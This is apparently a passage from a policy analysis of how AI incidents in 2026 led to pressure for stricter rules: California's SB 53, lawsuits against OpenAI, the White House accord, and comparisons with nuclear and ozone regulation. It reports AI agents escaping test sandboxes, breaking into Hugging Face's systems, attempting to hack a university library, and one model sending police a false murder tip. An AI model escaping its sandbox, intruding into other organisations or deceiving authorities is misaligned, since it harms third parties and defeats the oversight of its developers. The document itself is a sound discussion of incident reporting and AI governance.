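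American plants also became more reliable. In 1980 they produced less than 60% of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year, and since about 2000 they have produced around 90%. A typical reactor used to shut down unexpectedly several times a year, but from 2000 to 2022 it did so about once every two years, according to the NRC. Commercial pressure and experience also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the rules caused. But unexpected shutdowns cost money, so some safety measures probably recovered part of their cost by preventing them.

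As in the coal argument, strict rules for American developers could push customers to less careful developers abroad or to models that anyone can download. This risk is greater for burdensome controls than for reporting requirements, because telling a regulator about an escape takes little work, while building better sandboxes for every test may delay research by weeks.

### What set off the reactions of 2026

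The AI incidents of 2026 led to several demands for stricter rules. The table lists the events that prompted the main reactions, as far as public evidence shows.

| Reaction | What set it off | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53, August | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's voluntary disclosure | Lawmakers have promised bills |
| California investigates and sues OpenAI, September to November | The same announcements, followed by more disclosures | The case is in court |
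| Advocacy groups sue five AI companies, November | Company disclosures and press reports | The case is in court |
| White House accord, September | Not clear, but no mandatory report is known | Companies have deadlines to meet |
| European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Public disclosures and OpenAI's report to the AI Office | Formal investigations may follow |

OpenAI's report to the AI Office is the only one that a reporting law may have required. Europeans did not learn of the intrusion through that report, because OpenAI published its role. The reactions are therefore weak evidence for mandatory reporting and stronger evidence for publicity. Disclosure also depended on luck, since Hugging Face had security staff skilled enough to notice the agents and a reason to tell its users. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no outside victim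 to announce the incident.

### California's law

California began moving toward stricter AI rules before any of these incidents. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill that would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Mission Local reported that eight of the state's members of Congress had told him the bill's concerns were "hypothetical". He signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. A state can thus adopt AI rules without an accident, though the ones California adopted were modest.

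The Hugging Face intrusion led to calls for stricter rules. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for AI companies to be required to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes it as the first major AI company to seek changes to the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it.

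OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, with a duty to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. These would include behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The word "could" makes this a condition trigger. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and probably the Medicare breach, but it might not cover an agent that only reached the internet, as one did in late May.

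A company that asks for regulation may have several motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, who thinks more expensive rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI had told Newsom that young companies often could not absorb compliance costs that large firms could. Kimura still accepts that the safeguards may be necessary. His objection is also weaker because very few companies have passed SB 53's computing threshold.

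The request came in the last days of the legislative session, too late for quick action. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on AI safety. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that legislators then questioned company executives at a hearing on SB 53 in late October. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, promised a package of bills as soon as the legislature returned. Anthropic had meanwhile written to Newsom to say that courts should be able to block AI systems that pose severe risks.

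In November the governor's office recommended broader incident reporting. This looks like the start of step-by-step tightening, because one incident led to hearings, recommendations and promised bills. But SB 53 has not changed yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so another governor will decide whether to sign the bills.

Not everyone who had opposed the stricter bill changed their mind after the incident. When Mission Local asked the eight members of Congress whether they regretted their letter, most declined to comment or did not reply. Two, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had no regrets. People can agree that an incident was alarming but disagree about who should act on it. Khanna still favoured regulation, but by the federal government.

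### The lawsuits

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, acted against OpenAI under existing law. After announcing an investigation, he subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued it on 16 November. Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports that the case rests on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general ban on unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. He wants the court to impose civil penalties and make the company change its practices. He also calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

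The case matters for the race model because it would put some of the cost of an intrusion on the company that caused it. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. If he wins, an incident that looked harmless will have led to some liability without a catastrophe. The effect may be small, since the Unfair Competition Law generally allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and the total would depend on how the court counted violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more.

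The suit could also discourage openness. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta referred to 80 known incidents, many more than the 19 OpenAI had published by mid-October. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI company faces. Other developers may conclude that the company that discloses most gets sued first. That is a good reason to make reporting compulsory, because not reporting would then also carry a legal risk.

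Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups seek a court order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Because there is no public register of incidents, the groups had to rely largely on company disclosures or on reporting by outlets such as The New York Times, the BBC and ABC News.

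### The White House accord

The main new federal measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

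The accord came two months after OpenAI's disclosure, so the incidents may well have contributed to it, but the timing alone does not prove that. The accord is also a weak test of whether rules tighten, because companies can withdraw from a voluntary commitment without breaking the law. It could still lead to firmer rules if insurers, customers or Congress treated its standards as the normal minimum.

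### Borders and speed

Rules have spread between US states more easily than between countries. New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident before anyone had tested it, including the flaws that later excluded the Hugging Face intrusion. New York also improved on California's version with a shorter deadline and rulemaking powers, which is closer to the step-by-step tightening that the ratchet argument depends on.

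Rivalry is the main obstacle to tighter international rules. The Next Web reported that after OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, a Google DeepMind employee doubted that voluntary restraint would spread and asked whether xAI, another developer, would ever slow down by choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues more hopefully that states have a reason to cooperate, because none benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligent AI. Governments therefore have a reason to share what they learn from incidents even while they compete, but less reason to accept limits on their own developers. Neither the Paris Call nor the UN's appeal for a global framework has yet produced binding limits.

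Speed is probably the weakest part of the argument that reported incidents would tighten AI rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had an immediate-notification rule within about a year. Rules that took ten years were still useful because most of the same reactors were running. AI developers replace their models every few months. If California's governor signed a bill in autumn 2027, it would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Developers who released a new generation every four months would have released four by then.

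A duty to report any escape from a sandbox would still make sense for future models, but a list of forbidden hacking techniques would soon be out of date. Agencies with the power to update a list of reportable events can act faster than a legislature, and companies can act faster still. By late August, OpenAI had announced stricter isolation for its tests and more monitoring. But it can relax those measures just as quickly, and outsiders may not find out.

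### Could small steps get in the way of larger ones?

A modest law can give politicians an answer when people ask for a stronger one. After the intrusion, Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, and Newsom's spokesperson pointed to SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years.

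However, SB 53 did not displace the stronger bill, which Newsom had already vetoed. The realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law. Without SB 53, Cal OES would have had no threshold to explain at the August hearing, and legislators would have had no definition to criticize.

The 2015 declaration on nuclear safety is a more worrying precedent. Governments agreed to it in Vienna after failing to amend the treaty, and nobody has successfully revived the amendment. A weak federal AI law could have a similar effect if it also overrode state laws, since California could then no longer tighten its own rules after the next incident. A federal law that set only minimum requirements would avoid this.

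The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, shows that small steps can lead to large ones. At first it required countries only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. Within five years they had agreed that rich countries would stop producing most of them by 1996. The Protocol lets a qualified majority tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers, without each country having to ratify the change. Scientists could measure the damage, and manufacturers were developing substitutes to sell.

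An AI agreement could copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rule. Measurement would be harder, though reports of failed safeguards would help. Substitutes would be the hardest part to reproduce, because manufacturers could give up ozone-depleting chemicals and still sell refrigerators, while a limit on the most capable AI would require developers to give up the product itself.
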